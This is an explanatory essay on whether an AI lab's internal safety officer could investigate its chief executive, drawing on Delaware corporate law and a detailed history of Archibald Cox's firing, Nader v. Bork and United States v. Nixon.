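# Can an AI lab's safety officer investigate its chief executive? Removal protection and the firing of Archibald Cox

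## Who oversees whom in an AI lab, and what it takes to investigate a superior

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains large AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The leading labs have published safety policies that set out what tests a new model must go through and what precautions the company will take if the model turns out to be dangerous. They also employ people to make sure the company follows these policies. These employees mostly check the work of colleagues at their own level or below. Investigating the top of the company is harder. For example, to find out whether the chief executive overruled a test result or gave the directors a false account of one, an employee would need evidence from the chief executive's own messages and the memories of close colleagues, while working for the chief executive.

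### The company hierarchy

Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law is the place to look for who answers to whom. As McIntyre (2007) explains in *An Overview of the Stockholder's Statutory Right to Corporate Books and Records*, shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the company, and the board retains officers to run it from day to day. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and it may delegate most of its powers to committees of its own members. The board or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) determine how the company chooses its officers, including the chief executive, and how long they serve. The officers hire and dismiss the staff below them.

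Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove any director, or the whole board, "with or without cause". If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need a cause unless the company's founding document says otherwise. Some labs also give another body a role in governance. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, noted that a nonprofit governed OpenAI's business and that a trust could elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

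The chief executive formally answers to the board, but the board knows mostly what the chief executive tells it. Directors from outside management work part-time, as Schuett points out, and depend on executives who may report what they think the board wants to hear. Under Delaware law, a director who relies in good faith on the officers' reports is "fully protected". That seems sensible for ordinary business, since no part-time board could recheck everything, but it works badly when the officer making the report is the person whose conduct is in doubt.

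### Three kinds of overseer

An internal overseer is anyone in an organisation whose job includes checking its leaders. A lab could have three kinds, at different levels of the hierarchy.

The safety officer is the employee responsible for seeing that the lab follows its safety policy, whatever their title. The officer usually has a team, and both normally belong to management, so they ultimately report to the chief executive. Schuett describes the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use and which helps show where the officer and team fit. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line gives them expert help and also monitors and challenges them. A safety team fits most naturally in the second line, where it is close enough to the work to understand it and has the same boss as the people it challenges.

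Internal audit, the third line, reports to the board, usually to its audit committee, on whether management has the company's risks under control. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far it can rely on that assessment. At a lab, auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company had followed the substance of its safety policy or only met its formal requirements. As of 2024, Schuett could find no leading developer that seemed to have an internal audit function, though he relied on public information. He also concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent of them.

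A board-appointed investigator is a law firm, or a committee of directors with its own lawyers, that the board assigns temporarily to examine management's conduct. Who starts an internal investigation depends on whose conduct is at issue, according to the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Recommended Practices for Companies and Their Counsel in Conducting Internal Investigations* (2008). Senior management, the board, the audit committee or a special committee of directors with no stake in the matter may do so. The College counted more than 2,500 public companies that had hired outside lawyers for internal investigations since 2001.

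An inquiry can also start with lower-ranking staff and reach the chief executive. In the Delaware case *Perlegos v. Atmel Corporation*, Vice Chancellor Noble recounted how a company's audit committee began looking into travel expenses after the head of the travel department was found to have bought airline tickets fraudulently. The inquiry led to several senior managers, including a founder who was chairman, president and chief executive. While independent lawyers hired by the audit committee were still at work, the board set up a special committee of five directors from outside management. An employee in the travel office probably could not have pursued the inquiry as far as the chief executive.

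Such a committee differs from another group of subordinates because it is independent of the people it examines. In *Internal Investigations Special Committees Resource*, Markel and Murray (2017) advise boards to appoint at least two independent directors, preferably three, to keep management and the company's own lawyers out of the decisions, and to let the committee hire lawyers the company does not regularly use. They tell boards to expect the committee's independence to be challenged in court. Delaware judges have seen a conflict of interest in a director's 50-year friendship with the chairman, and in a private plane that a director and her husband co-owned with the controlling shareholder.

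### Dismissal at will and dismissal for cause

Unlike directors on a special committee, a safety officer usually owes the job to the chief executive, and in the United States that job is insecure by default. Every state but Montana presumes that employment is at will, which means, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, that the employer can end it at any time for any legal reason or none. Most other countries allow dismissal only for cause, so a safety officer in a lab's London office may be harder to fire than a colleague in San Francisco with the same duties.

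The at-will rule is a presumption that a contract can replace. Under for-cause removal, the employer may dismiss someone only for listed reasons, such as misconduct or neglect of duty. Removal protection is a broader term for any binding rule that limits who may dismiss an overseer, for what reasons, or by what procedure. For example, a lab could require a board vote to dismiss the safety officer without restricting the reasons. Delaware's statute leaves officers' terms to the bylaws or the board, so a company seems free to give its safety officer a fixed term, though that part of the statute doesn't require it to.

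### Subpoenas and access rights

A safety officer investigating the chief executive needs to both keep the job and get the evidence. Two legal tools for getting evidence are easy to confuse.

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over evidence, and a court can enforce it. According to Chambers' *Financial Crime 2026*, a guide for lawyers, a company or witness that wilfully fails to produce subpoenaed documents risks criminal contempt and perhaps further charges for obstructing justice.

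An access right is a standing entitlement to see an organisation's records and question its staff. Its strength depends on its source. In a Delaware company, the directors have the strongest access right. Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets a director examine the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the director can go to the state's Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. The law firm Morris James describes this access as "virtually unfettered".

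Shareholders get much less access to records. A shareholder must make a written demand under oath, state a proper purpose and describe the records sought with reasonable precision. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can go to the same court, but for most records the shareholder has the burden of proof. The court can mainly order the company to produce formal records, such as minutes, financial statements and the materials that went to the board. These would not normally include a chief executive's private messages.

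Section 220 contains nothing at all for employees. A safety officer who is not a director has no right under it to open a single file. (The officer might persuade one director to ask, which could be a better route than any the officer has alone, but the director would then be the one investigating.)

No private employee has subpoena power. To investigate, a safety officer therefore relies on a company rule requiring staff to cooperate, a contract, the board's backing, or an outside authority, such as a prosecutor or regulator, that can issue subpoenas. Company investigators can put some pressure on ordinary staff, because employees who refuse to answer may lose their jobs. But the power to dismiss staff belongs to the employer. A safety officer can use the threat of dismissal against an engineer if the chief executive agrees, but only the board can use it against the chief executive.

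Even the board has less leverage over people who have left the company. Markel and Murray recommend that a special committee have authority to obtain documents and to interview any current employee, but it can only "request" an interview with a former one. They also suggest that the committee ask the company to warn it when a relevant witness is about to leave, so that the committee's lawyers can interview them first. If a chief executive resigns partway through an inquiry, the committee may lose much of the evidence.

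### The levers a superior holds

Dismissal is the most visible of six powers a superior can use against an investigator, but a superior who has the other five may never need it. The table shows how each power works against a safety officer who reports to the chief executive, and how a board appointing a special committee can keep that power from management. The right-hand column draws mostly on the advice of Markel and Murray.

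| Lever | What a chief executive can do to a safety officer | What a board can do for a special committee |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Choose someone loyal, or someone without the skill to find much | Appoint only independent directors, who then choose their own lawyers |
| Dismissal | End the job, usually without giving a reason | Rely on directors, whom shareholders can remove and the chief executive as such cannot |
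| Pay and budget | Hold back a raise, staff or computing time | Set members' pay before the work starts or after it ends, and let them hire advisers at the company's expense |
| Scope | Rule that a question is not a safety question | Define the scope in a written resolution, and widen it if the committee asks |
| Access to records | Refuse a file, or delay it until it no longer matters | Authorise the committee to obtain documents and to order the company to preserve them |
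| Existence of the post | Merge, rename or abolish it | Create the committee by resolution, though a board that can create a committee can presumably dissolve it |

The last row matters because a rule against dismissing the safety officer may give little protection if the company can dissolve the office. In February 2026, Tech Brew (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved a seven-person team set up in 2024 to keep the company's work in line with its founding mission. The team's leader said that its research was wrapping up, and took a new title. That summer, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both reports show how hard it can be for outsiders to tell a reorganisation from the removal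 of an overseer, though neither shows that OpenAI meant to stop an inquiry.

### The argument that a subordinate cannot compel a superior

Put the levers together and a general argument suggests itself, one that would make the whole idea of investigating one's own boss look confused:

1. The subordinate borrows all of their power from the superior.
2. The superior can take back whatever they have lent.
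3. So an order from the subordinate to the superior is only a request, which the superior will grant for as long as granting it costs less than taking the power back.

The later cases test this argument at three points. One is the claim that a safety officer's power is borrowed from the chief executive. This fits an officer whose post exists because the chief executive wanted it, but it fits much less well where the power comes from a statute, a regulator or the board. Inspectors general, bank risk officers, outside assessors and board inquiries into a chief executive are all relevant to this claim.

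The claim that the superior can take the power back could mean that they have the legal right to do so or that they could do it in practice. A superior may dismiss an overseer without having the right to, or may have the right but not dare to use it. We therefore need to ask two things about the cases on removal protection: whether a superior who signs a rule limiting their own power is legally bound to obey it, and what happens if they don't.

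The conclusion also may not follow from the premises. Someone who can revoke another person's power tomorrow might still be bound by it today, just as a landlord who can give a month's notice must honor the tenancy until the month is up. President Nixon's lawyers in effect denied this for the executive branch when they told the Supreme Court that courts had no authority to decide a dispute between a president and a prosecutor in his own administration.

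The dispute over Nixon's White House tapes is the usual comparison because the same demand from the same office had both possible outcomes. In October 1973 Nixon had Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was seeking the tapes, dismissed. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand tapes over to Cox's successor. Cox also had written protection against removal. Judge Gesell held in *Nader v. Bork* (1973) that without it the Attorney General could have fired him "at any time and for any reason". An American safety officer employed at will is in roughly that position.

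## The firing of Archibald Cox, October 1973

Cox got his written protection because the Senate wanted someone outside the Justice Department's usual hierarchy to investigate the White House. On June 17, 1972, agents of President Nixon's re-election committee had broken into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate office complex in Washington. Prosecutors won convictions against seven men in January 1973, but one of them then told the judge, John Sirica, that government witnesses had lied and that other people involved had not been identified at the trial. By the end of April, the Attorney General, the acting director of the FBI and two of Nixon's closest aides had resigned.

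Nixon chose Elliot Richardson as the new Attorney General, the head of the Justice Department. According to Lawfare's *Could Trump Remove Special Counsel Robert Mueller?*, the Senate Judiciary Committee insisted that Richardson agree to a special prosecutor before the Senate confirmed him. A special prosecutor is a lawyer from outside the usual chain of command who investigates high officials. Richardson picked Cox, a Harvard law professor, and they settled the terms of the post with the committee's approval. Cox took office on May 25.

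### The charter

The terms became a Justice Department regulation. Cox's office, the Watergate Special Prosecution Force, set them out in its own report of 1975, along with some further promises that Richardson made to Cox. Between them, the regulation and the promises dealt with five of the six levers that a superior normally holds over an investigator. (The sixth is appointment, which Richardson had already used.)

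- Dismissal: the Attorney General could remove Cox only for "extraordinary improprieties".
- Budget and staff: Richardson promised adequate funding and left Cox to hire and supervise his own people.
- Scope: Cox could investigate the break-in, any offence arising from the 1972 presidential election that he thought he should take on, and allegations against the President, the White House staff or presidential appointees.
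- Access to records: Cox alone would decide whether to contest a claim of national security or of executive privilege, a president's claimed right to keep his communications confidential.
- Existence of the post: Cox would carry on until he judged the work complete, or until a date that he and the Attorney General both accepted.

The ground for dismissal was very narrow. Lawfare points out that Congress later used the looser standard of "good cause" when it wrote protection for such prosecutors into law. The provision on records was weaker than it looks, since it entitled Cox to argue in court for White House evidence but not to obtain it. Congress had passed no law to protect the post, so these protections depended on a rule the Attorney General had issued and on the Attorney General's word.

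The charter mostly worked for five months. Cox first came under pressure over the scope of his investigation. Richardson asked him several times whether he was exceeding it, for example by looking into how Nixon had paid for his two homes. In July Richardson suggested that the department's Criminal Division should screen allegations before they reached Cox. In August, citing complaints from the White House, he proposed rewriting the charter with tighter limits and putting a consultant between Cox and the agencies that held national security files. Cox rejected all of these proposals. He thought the charter left such decisions to him, and Richardson did not insist. A subordinate with an ordinary job description would probably have had to accept at least one of them.

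### From the subpoena to the Stennis proposal

In June 1973 John Dean, Nixon's former White House counsel, told a Senate committee that the President and his closest advisers had helped cover up the break-in. It was Dean's word against Nixon's until July 16, when a former White House official told the committee that Nixon had been recording his meetings and telephone calls since 1971.

Cox asked for recordings but did not get them. On July 23 he issued a subpoena for the tapes and notes of nine conversations on behalf of a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence and decides whether to bring charges. This matters for the argument that a subordinate's power is always borrowed from the superior, because the grand jury's power to demand evidence did not come from Nixon and he could not revoke it. But he could try to remove Cox from his job, and without it Cox could not act for the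 grand jury.

Judge Sirica ordered Nixon to comply, and Nixon appealed. The appeals court first suggested that the two sides compromise, but they failed to reach an agreement. On October 12 it upheld Sirica's order with some changes Cox had asked for. Sirica was to listen to the tapes himself, hold back anything executive privilege properly covered, and give the rest to the grand jury.

Nixon had until October 19 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. He let the deadline pass and announced his own proposal. John Stennis, a senator from Mississippi, would listen to the tapes and check a written summary of them. The summary would go to Cox and the grand jury. In return, Cox would stop litigating over the nine tapes and would never seek any others.

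Cox explained his refusal at a news conference the next day, a Saturday. He said that a court would probably not admit edited summaries as evidence, and that he could not investigate properly if he gave up the right to ask for more tapes. He also objected to being ordered to accept, since Richardson had promised him independence. The second objection seems to me the weightiest. A prosecutor might manage with poor summaries of nine conversations, but the proposal would also have stopped Cox from seeking other recordings he later found he needed.

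### The night of October 20

The Attorney General had appointed Cox, so Nixon went through the Attorney General to remove him. *The Firing of Archibald Cox* (Stephens, Cox and colleagues, 1987) gives a detailed account of that day, but it comes from a partisan source. It is a Justice Department chronology that was circulated inside the White House while President Reagan was trying to put Robert Bork on the Supreme Court. (The Cox cited here was a White House lawyer, not the prosecutor.) The chronology draws heavily on Bork's own testimony and interviews and presents him favorably.

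According to the chronology, Nixon asked Richardson to fire Cox at once and, if Richardson felt he had to resign, to wait a week because of a crisis in the Middle East. Richardson said he had promised the Senate that the prosecutor would be independent, and he resigned that day. Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, then gave the same order to Richardson's deputy, William Ruckelshaus, who felt bound by the same promise and refused. Accounts differ on whether Ruckelshaus resigned or Nixon fired him.

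Bork, the Solicitor General, was next in line. He normally argued the government's cases before the Supreme Court. He had taken his post before Richardson arrived and had promised the Senate nothing about Cox. He decided that he could fire Cox but ought to resign afterwards, to avoid looking like an "apparatchik" who had done it to keep his job. Richardson and Ruckelshaus urged him to stay for the sake of the department. That evening Bork went to the White House and signed a letter that Nixon's lawyers had drafted. It dismissed Cox "effective at once" and gave no reason beyond the President's instruction.

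On Tuesday, October 23, Bork also revoked the regulation that had created Cox's post and backdated the change to October 21. Even with the backdating, the rule against dismissing Cox was still in force on the night Bork dismissed him.

### Staff, files and tapes

FBI agents occupied the offices of Cox, Richardson and Ruckelshaus on Saturday night to stop anyone from removing documents. Bork had agreed to this, and on Sunday he replaced the agents with the department's own guards. Cox's staff asked Judge Sirica to protect the files, and he issued an order limiting access to them and barring their removal. So the investigation's records survived partly because a court was already involved.

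The staff learned that they now worked for the Criminal Division. They were angry and doubted that their office would last, but they agreed to keep working for the time being, and grand jury sessions resumed on Tuesday as planned. According to the chronology that Stephens and colleagues circulated, Haig also wanted three of Cox's senior lawyers dismissed. Bork refused because the delay would have subverted the investigation, and he told Cox's deputies that they could still go to court for evidence. The account of the three lawyers should be treated with some caution because it comes from a 1975 magazine item and is flattering to Bork. The staff kept their jobs even though the charter's removal clause covered only the Special Prosecutor, who had lost his.

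Bork always maintained that he had saved the inquiry. The Los Angeles Times' *Bork Defends His '73 Firing of Cox* (1987) quotes him telling senators that year that "my moral and professional lives were on the line" if anything happened to it.

Nixon announced on October 23 that he would obey the subpoena for the tapes after all. His lawyer assured Sirica that all nine recordings would arrive, but within days another White House lawyer said that two of the conversations had never been recorded. Then it emerged that a hum covered about eighteen and a half minutes of a third conversation. Experts chosen by both sides reported in January 1974 that someone had deliberately erased that stretch in several passes and that nobody could recover it. A long investigation narrowed the possible culprits to a small group but never established who did it. Cox's office had won the argument over access but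 did not get everything it had asked for, because the people under investigation had kept the only copy.

### The reaction, and Leon Jaworski

Western Union reported that a record 71,000 telegrams about the firing reached its Washington office in the first 36 hours. A poll for NBC News that week found that 44% of Americans favoured impeaching Nixon and 43% opposed it. This was the first time supporters had outnumbered opponents, though the gap was well within the margin of error. Members of the House introduced many impeachment resolutions, and the formal process began on October 30. Other members introduced bills to let judges appoint the next special prosecutor, or otherwise put the post outside the President's control.

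Nixon gave way quickly. On October 26 he said that Bork would appoint a new special prosecutor, and on November 1 Bork named Leon Jaworski, who took office four days later. It is unclear how much of the choice was Bork's. The Justice Department's summary attributes it to him, but the more detailed chronology behind it also cites an account in which Haig telephoned Jaworski, persuaded him to come to Washington and seemed to Jaworski to be the person in charge. If that account is right, the White House had a large say in choosing the prosecutor who would investigate it.

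Jaworski's charter repeated Cox's almost word for word, including the clause on extraordinary improprieties, and added one safeguard. Before removing him, the President had to consult eight leaders of Congress and find that their "consensus" supported the removal. The eight were the majority and minority leaders of both houses and the senior member of each party on the two Judiciary Committees. Bork told senators that a consensus meant six of the eight. A later amendment applied the same condition to any change in Jaworski's jurisdiction. *Enforcing Subpoenas* (1974) records Bork's testimony that Jaworski had the power to go to court if the White House withheld evidence, and that this was "clear and understood on all sides".

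Tillman and Blackman, in *What We Did and Did Not Argue in United States v. Trump*, call the independence that these rules gave Jaworski unmatched since. The rules as written seem to support that, but the one that let a handful of members of Congress block his removal may have been unlawful. Entin (2012), a law professor, compares it with *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could remove a postmaster. He thinks letting a few members block a removal may be even harder to defend than requiring a vote of the full Senate. Nixon's lawyers cited *Myers* for other purposes in the tapes litigation but never used it against this clause, so Jaworski's strongest protection went untested.

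### *Nader v. Bork*

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and three members of Congress sued Bork over the dismissal. Gesell dismissed Nader from the case because the firing had not injured him in any way the law recognised. He let the members of Congress continue because they had to vote on bills, and on impeachment, and those votes depended partly on whether the firing was legal. Bork's lawyers argued that the dispute was over because Jaworski was now at work. Gesell disagreed, saying Jaworski could be fired too "if he presses too hard". He ruled on November 14, twenty-five days after the firing.

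He took the dismissal itself first, and his reasoning went as follows:

1. Congress had given the Attorney General the power to hire Cox and to set the terms of his service.
2. Congress could have limited the grounds for firing Cox, and it could leave the Attorney General to set such limits instead.
3. Richardson did set them, in a regulation.
4. A regulation that an official issues with Congress's authority has the force of law, and it binds the department that issued it.
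5. Bork's side freely admitted that Cox had committed no extraordinary impropriety.
6. So the dismissal was illegal.

The fourth step is the most important, and it was not new. The Supreme Court had ruled twice in the 1950s that a government department may not dismiss an employee in breach of its own rules on dismissal. Superiors can therefore legally bind themselves by a rule, at least where a statute backs it, until someone validly changes the rule.

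Bork had offered a different theory at a press conference on October 24. He said that he had obviously amended the regulation by firing Cox, and that to argue otherwise was a "legalism". I don't think this works. If breaking a rule were enough to repeal it, no official could ever break a rule of their own department, and a promise like the one in Cox's charter would never have any force.

As a stronger fallback, Bork's lawyers argued that even if the firing was illegal on Saturday, Bork had abolished the whole office on Tuesday, and Cox's job with it. Gesell rejected this on two grounds. First, under the charter the Special Prosecutor would continue until he finished or agreed to stop. Gesell read this as a bar on abolishing the office without its holder's consent, and he saw no reason why an Attorney General could not bind himself and his successors in this way. Second, even without that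 clause, a department may not revoke its regulations arbitrarily, and Bork had recreated the office under almost the same rules less than three weeks after abolishing it. Gesell called the manoeuvre "simply a ruse" to get rid of Cox while keeping the office, and held that the revocation had no legal force.

In 1987, partisans disagreed about which part of Gesell's ruling mattered. The Reagan White House described it as a decision about the revoked regulation, which made Bork's offence sound like a procedural mistake. Peck and Schroeder (1987), in *Response Prepared to White House Analysis of Judge Bork's Record*, replied that Gesell had ruled separately on the firing and the revocation, and that his formal order mentions only the firing. They were working for Senator Joe Biden, who chaired the committee considering Bork's nomination, but the text of the opinion supports their reading. They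 added that Bork could not have made the firing lawful by revoking the regulation first, because revoking it for that purpose, in the middle of the fight over the tapes, would have been just as arbitrary.

How far this protects anyone else is less certain. Just Security's *The Constitutional Challenge to Robert Mueller's Appointment (Part IV)*, a 2018 analysis of a later special counsel's position, said an Attorney General can generally scrap such rules by giving a reasoned explanation, and expected politics to be the main deterrent. If Bork had closed the office for good, for some general reason, and left the work to ordinary prosecutors, there would have been no ruse, and only Gesell's reading of the consent clause would have been an obstacle. Anyone drafting a similar rule for a company, or any other organisation that can rewrite its own rules, would want to copy that clause.

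The plaintiffs also relied on what Richardson had told the Senate. Gesell held that these commitments "had no legal effect", whatever their moral or political weight, because Congress had neither made Cox's post subject to confirmation nor passed a law to protect it. Yet Richardson and Ruckelshaus refused to fire Cox on October 20 because of this unenforceable promise, and Nixon lost his two most senior law officers that night. The regulation was legally binding and applied to Bork, as Acting Attorney General, as much as it had to Richardson, but Bork still signed the letter firing Cox.

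Gesell gave no remedy beyond the declaration. The plaintiffs had asked him to reinstate Cox and to halt the investigation until Cox resumed control of it. He refused, partly because Cox had not joined the lawsuit or asked for his job back and was known to be returning to Harvard, and partly because Jaworski was already at work and interrupting him would have helped nobody. We therefore cannot tell from the ruling whether a court would have reinstated Cox if he had sought it. Cox did not need the job back, since he went on, as Entin notes, to a visiting professorship at Cambridge and then to one of Harvard's highest academic positions. Most employees who lose a job for investigating the boss cannot count on finding such work, so they would have more reason to sue.

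### Did the rule make firing him more expensive?

The charter failed to keep Cox in his post. It could still have been worth having if it meant that firing him did Nixon so much political damage that he had to restore the office and thought harder about firing another prosecutor. Entin gives the main reason to doubt that the charter had this effect. He argues that the special prosecutor was a political response to a political crisis, and that people who wanted stronger legal protection after 1973 wrongly focused on what happened to Cox, who was fine, instead of what happened to Nixon, whose credibility collapsed and who had to accept Jaworski as Cox's successor.

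The dates support Entin's account. Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes on October 23 and announced a new prosecutor on October 26, and Jaworski was in office by November 5. Gesell did not rule until November 14, so Nixon did not retreat because a court enforced the regulation.

The regulation might still have mattered before any judge looked at it, by giving the public a simple test that the firing failed. Nobody had to argue about whether Cox was a good prosecutor, because the regulation allowed dismissal on only one ground and the government did not claim that it applied. Reporters were asking Bork about the regulation within four days. I find this plausible, but the regulation's effect is hard to isolate, because on the same weekend Nixon also defied a court order that he could no longer appeal, and lost an Attorney General and a deputy who refused to fire Cox. Any of these could have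 caused an uproar without the others. The Watergate Special Prosecution Force blamed the outcry on the dismissal and the withheld tapes together. It also thought that the Senate's televised hearings over the summer, which did not depend on the regulation, had built up much of the public support that forced the office's return.

The refusals to fire Cox are better evidence that the rule mattered, though they are ambiguous too. Richardson cited his promise to the Senate, but he had negotiated the promise and the regulation together, and the regulation turned a vague assurance of independence into a specific commitment about when he could fire Cox. Without that wording, he might have found it easier to convince himself that firing Cox was consistent with his promise. This is a guess about his conscience, and it assumes he was the kind of person who would resign.

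After Gesell's ruling, Alan Morrison, one of the lawyers who had brought the case, said he believed that one of its effects was to serve notice on the President, according to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Nixon did not fire Jaworski, even though Jaworski did more to provoke a dismissal than Cox had. By the spring of 1974 Jaworski was demanding recordings of 64 more conversations, and a grand jury had authorised him to name Nixon as an unindicted participant in the cover-up.

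An episode that May suggests how the protection worked in practice. Nixon's lawyers argued in court that Jaworski, as an employee of the executive branch, had no authority to take the President to court for evidence. Jaworski had promised when he took the job to tell Congress about any such challenge, so he wrote at once to the chairmen of the two Judiciary Committees. The next day the Senate committee passed a resolution supporting him. Two days later the new Attorney General, William Saxbe, who had taken office on the condition that Jaworski would remain independent, promised the committee that he would back Jaworski.

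The legal and political explanations are hard to separate here. Jaworski's terms involved named members of Congress in any attempt to remove him, and those members were ready to act. But the House was already considering impeachment, and a second dismissal would very likely have ended Nixon's presidency regardless of the regulation. I suspect that politics mattered more than the rule in October 1973, and that the rule helped by making the breach easy to see and, in Jaworski's case, by settling in advance who would hear about the next one. I doubt a rule like Cox's would do much where no outsiders are watching, or where they have no power over the person who broke it.

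Congress dropped its bills to protect the office. Jaworski had said that he would welcome a statute but was satisfied with his charter, and several judges, including Sirica and Gesell, opposed having courts appoint a prosecutor. When Nixon refused to hand over the 64 conversations, still only a regulation protected Jaworski from removal. This time Nixon left the prosecutor in place and fought the subpoena up to the Supreme Court.

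## The Nixon tapes case: when a subordinate's demand can bind a superior

Jaworski wanted the 64 conversations as evidence for a trial, which put him in a weaker legal position than Cox. Cox had gone to court on behalf of a grand jury, which belongs to the judicial branch. But prosecutors abuse a grand jury if they keep using it to gather trial evidence after it has charged someone, so Jaworski had to ask in the government's own name. The dispute was now between a president and a member of his own administration, and Nixon's lawyers could argue that no judge had authority to settle it.

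### What Jaworski asked for

On March 1, 1974, a grand jury charged seven men with offences that included conspiring to obstruct justice. All had worked in the White House or for Nixon's re-election committee, among them a former Attorney General, John Mitchell, and Nixon's two closest aides, H. R. Haldeman and John Ehrlichman. The trial was due to start on September 9.

On April 18, at Jaworski's request, Judge Sirica's court subpoenaed Nixon for tapes and papers from particular meetings. Chief Justice Burger (1974) explains in *U.S. v. Nixon* that Jaworski could give the time, place and participants of each meeting because he already had the White House's daily logs. Without them, he could hardly have written a subpoena specific enough to hold up in court.

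Nixon responded on April 30 by publishing 1,216 pages of edited transcripts, which included parts of 20 of the conversations that Jaworski wanted. The next day his lawyer, James St. Clair, asked the court to cancel the subpoena. St. Clair argued that courts could not hear a dispute inside the executive branch, that only the President could decide whether to reveal confidential talks with his advisers, and that Jaworski had not met the ordinary requirements for a subpoena before trial.

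Sirica rejected all three arguments on May 20. Nixon appealed on May 24, and on the same day Jaworski asked the Supreme Court to take the case without waiting for the appeals court. The Supreme Court agreed a week later. Normally, someone who resists a subpoena has to disobey the judge and risk punishment for contempt before they can appeal. The Court excused Nixon from this because it thought it "unseemly" to make a president defy a court just to get a hearing. The justices heard the case on July 8 and decided it on July 24.

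### One executive, one will

The Supreme Court hearing transcript, *United States v. Richard M. Nixon* (1974), contains St. Clair's fullest statement of the intra-branch argument. The Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the President, and St. Clair argued that this power includes deciding whom to prosecute and with what evidence. On his account, the Attorney General exercises it only as the President's "surrogate", and a prosecutor ranks below the Attorney General. Nixon and Jaworski therefore could not be opposing parties, because Nixon alone decided the executive branch's position on the tapes.

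St. Clair illustrated this with the example of a United States attorney, an ordinary federal prosecutor, who subpoenas the President's papers. The President would tell the Attorney General to have the prosecutor withdraw the demand. If the prosecutor refused on principle, St. Clair said, "you would have a new United States Attorney." The justice questioning him thought he was probably right that such a case would never reach the Court. St. Clair also compared the dispute to one between two committees of Congress, which no court would settle.

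St. Clair had two answers to the objection that Nixon had agreed to Jaworski's independence. First, he said, Nixon had given up only some of his powers. Jaworski could decide whom to charge and when, but nobody had given him the right to decide which of the President's own conversations would become evidence. Jaworski accepted that he had no such right, and claimed only that he could ask a court to decide. Second, St. Clair said that even if Nixon had agreed to let a court decide, it would make no difference, because two parties cannot give a court jurisdiction by agreement. This is correct as a general rule, and the justices did not dispute it.

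St. Clair also made a briefer, democratic argument for his position. Voters had chosen Nixon to hold all the powers of a president, while Jaworski was unelected. St. Clair saw a prosecutor who could take the President to court as the start of a fourth branch of government.

Alexander Bickel, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, put the case for Nixon differently in a New York Times article, *On Mr. Jaworski's Quarrel with Mr. Nixon* (1974). According to *The Law*, Time magazine's report on the debate, Bickel argued that Nixon could lawfully end the confrontation by firing Jaworski. American federal courts do not give advice, and a judgment that the losing side is free to cancel looks a lot like advice.

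Bickel reached his conclusion reluctantly. He thought Nixon had lost the right to present himself as the country's chief law officer if anyone charged him with obstructing justice. Nixon was publicly insisting that Haldeman and Ehrlichman were innocent, and Bickel pointed out that prosecutors don't go ahead with charges against people they believe are innocent.

### A power that nobody had used

Paul Bator, a Harvard expert on jurisdiction, accepted that Nixon could fire Jaworski but did not see why a power Nixon had not used should stop a court from hearing the case. He pointed out that government bodies had opposed each other in court for years. In one case, the government challenged a decision by the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated railroads, because the decision raised the government's rail shipping costs. The Attorney General appeared on both sides,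 and the Supreme Court still decided the case.

The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because the commission was an independent agency outside the President's direct control, whereas Jaworski worked in the Justice Department. Albert and Simon (1974), in *Enforcing Subpoenas Against the President*, replied that this distinction is less clear than it looks. Both kinds of body carry out laws passed by Congress, and the heads of some independent agencies have no more protection from dismissal than many executive officials do.

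Albert and Simon, who taught law at Yale, agreed with Bator's conclusion but not with all of his reasoning. Bator had relied partly on a tradition that lets citizens sue an official as if he were a private wrongdoer. Albert and Simon thought this tradition didn't help Jaworski, because he was suing as a public official and had suffered no private wrong.

Their own argument was that a superior's wishes are not law. Suppose that the Secretary of the Interior issues a valid regulation and someone later breaks it. In court, the defendant points out that the President has publicly criticised the regulation and threatened to fire the Secretary for refusing to withdraw it. No judge would accept this defence, because the regulation is the law until someone repeals it. If the unused power to fire an official were enough to cancel the official's acts, any complaint by the President about those acts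 would have the force of law.

Attorney General Roger Taney had given similar advice in 1831. According to Time, President Andrew Jackson wanted a federal prosecutor to drop a case about jewels stolen from the Princess of Orange. Taney told Jackson that the case would go on as long as the prosecutor stayed in office, because the President could not give orders to the court. If the prosecutor would not cooperate, Jackson would have to replace him. So Taney thought a president could dismiss a prosecutor but could not make the prosecutor's decisions.

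Even if Jaworski had the right to ask for a ruling, Bickel's point about advisory opinions would still need an answer, because the ruling could be pointless. Albert and Simon distinguished between revising a judgment and depriving the winner of its benefits. Courts refuse to act when an official can review their decision and reach a different one on the same issue, as when an early law let the Secretary of War turn down pensions that judges had approved. But they often give judgments that later events may make worthless. For example, a court can order an agency to reconsider a benefit it wrongly refused, and the agency may then find a lawful reason to refuse it again. Nixon could not review the Court's ruling on privilege and could at most remove Jaworski, who had won it.

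They even imagined an order requiring Nixon to hand over the tapes unless he dismissed Jaworski within thirty days. They were unsure whether such an order would be proper, but they thought it would be a real judgment because no other official could revise it.

A president who can fire a prosecutor at any time must still do so before he can ignore him. Albert and Simon argued that this requirement matters for political reasons. To fire Jaworski, Nixon would have had to break his promises in public and accept the consequences, including a greater risk of impeachment. After October 1973, those consequences would have been severe. If the Court had treated his unused power to fire Jaworski as if he had already used it, Nixon would have had the benefit of a second firing without facing them.

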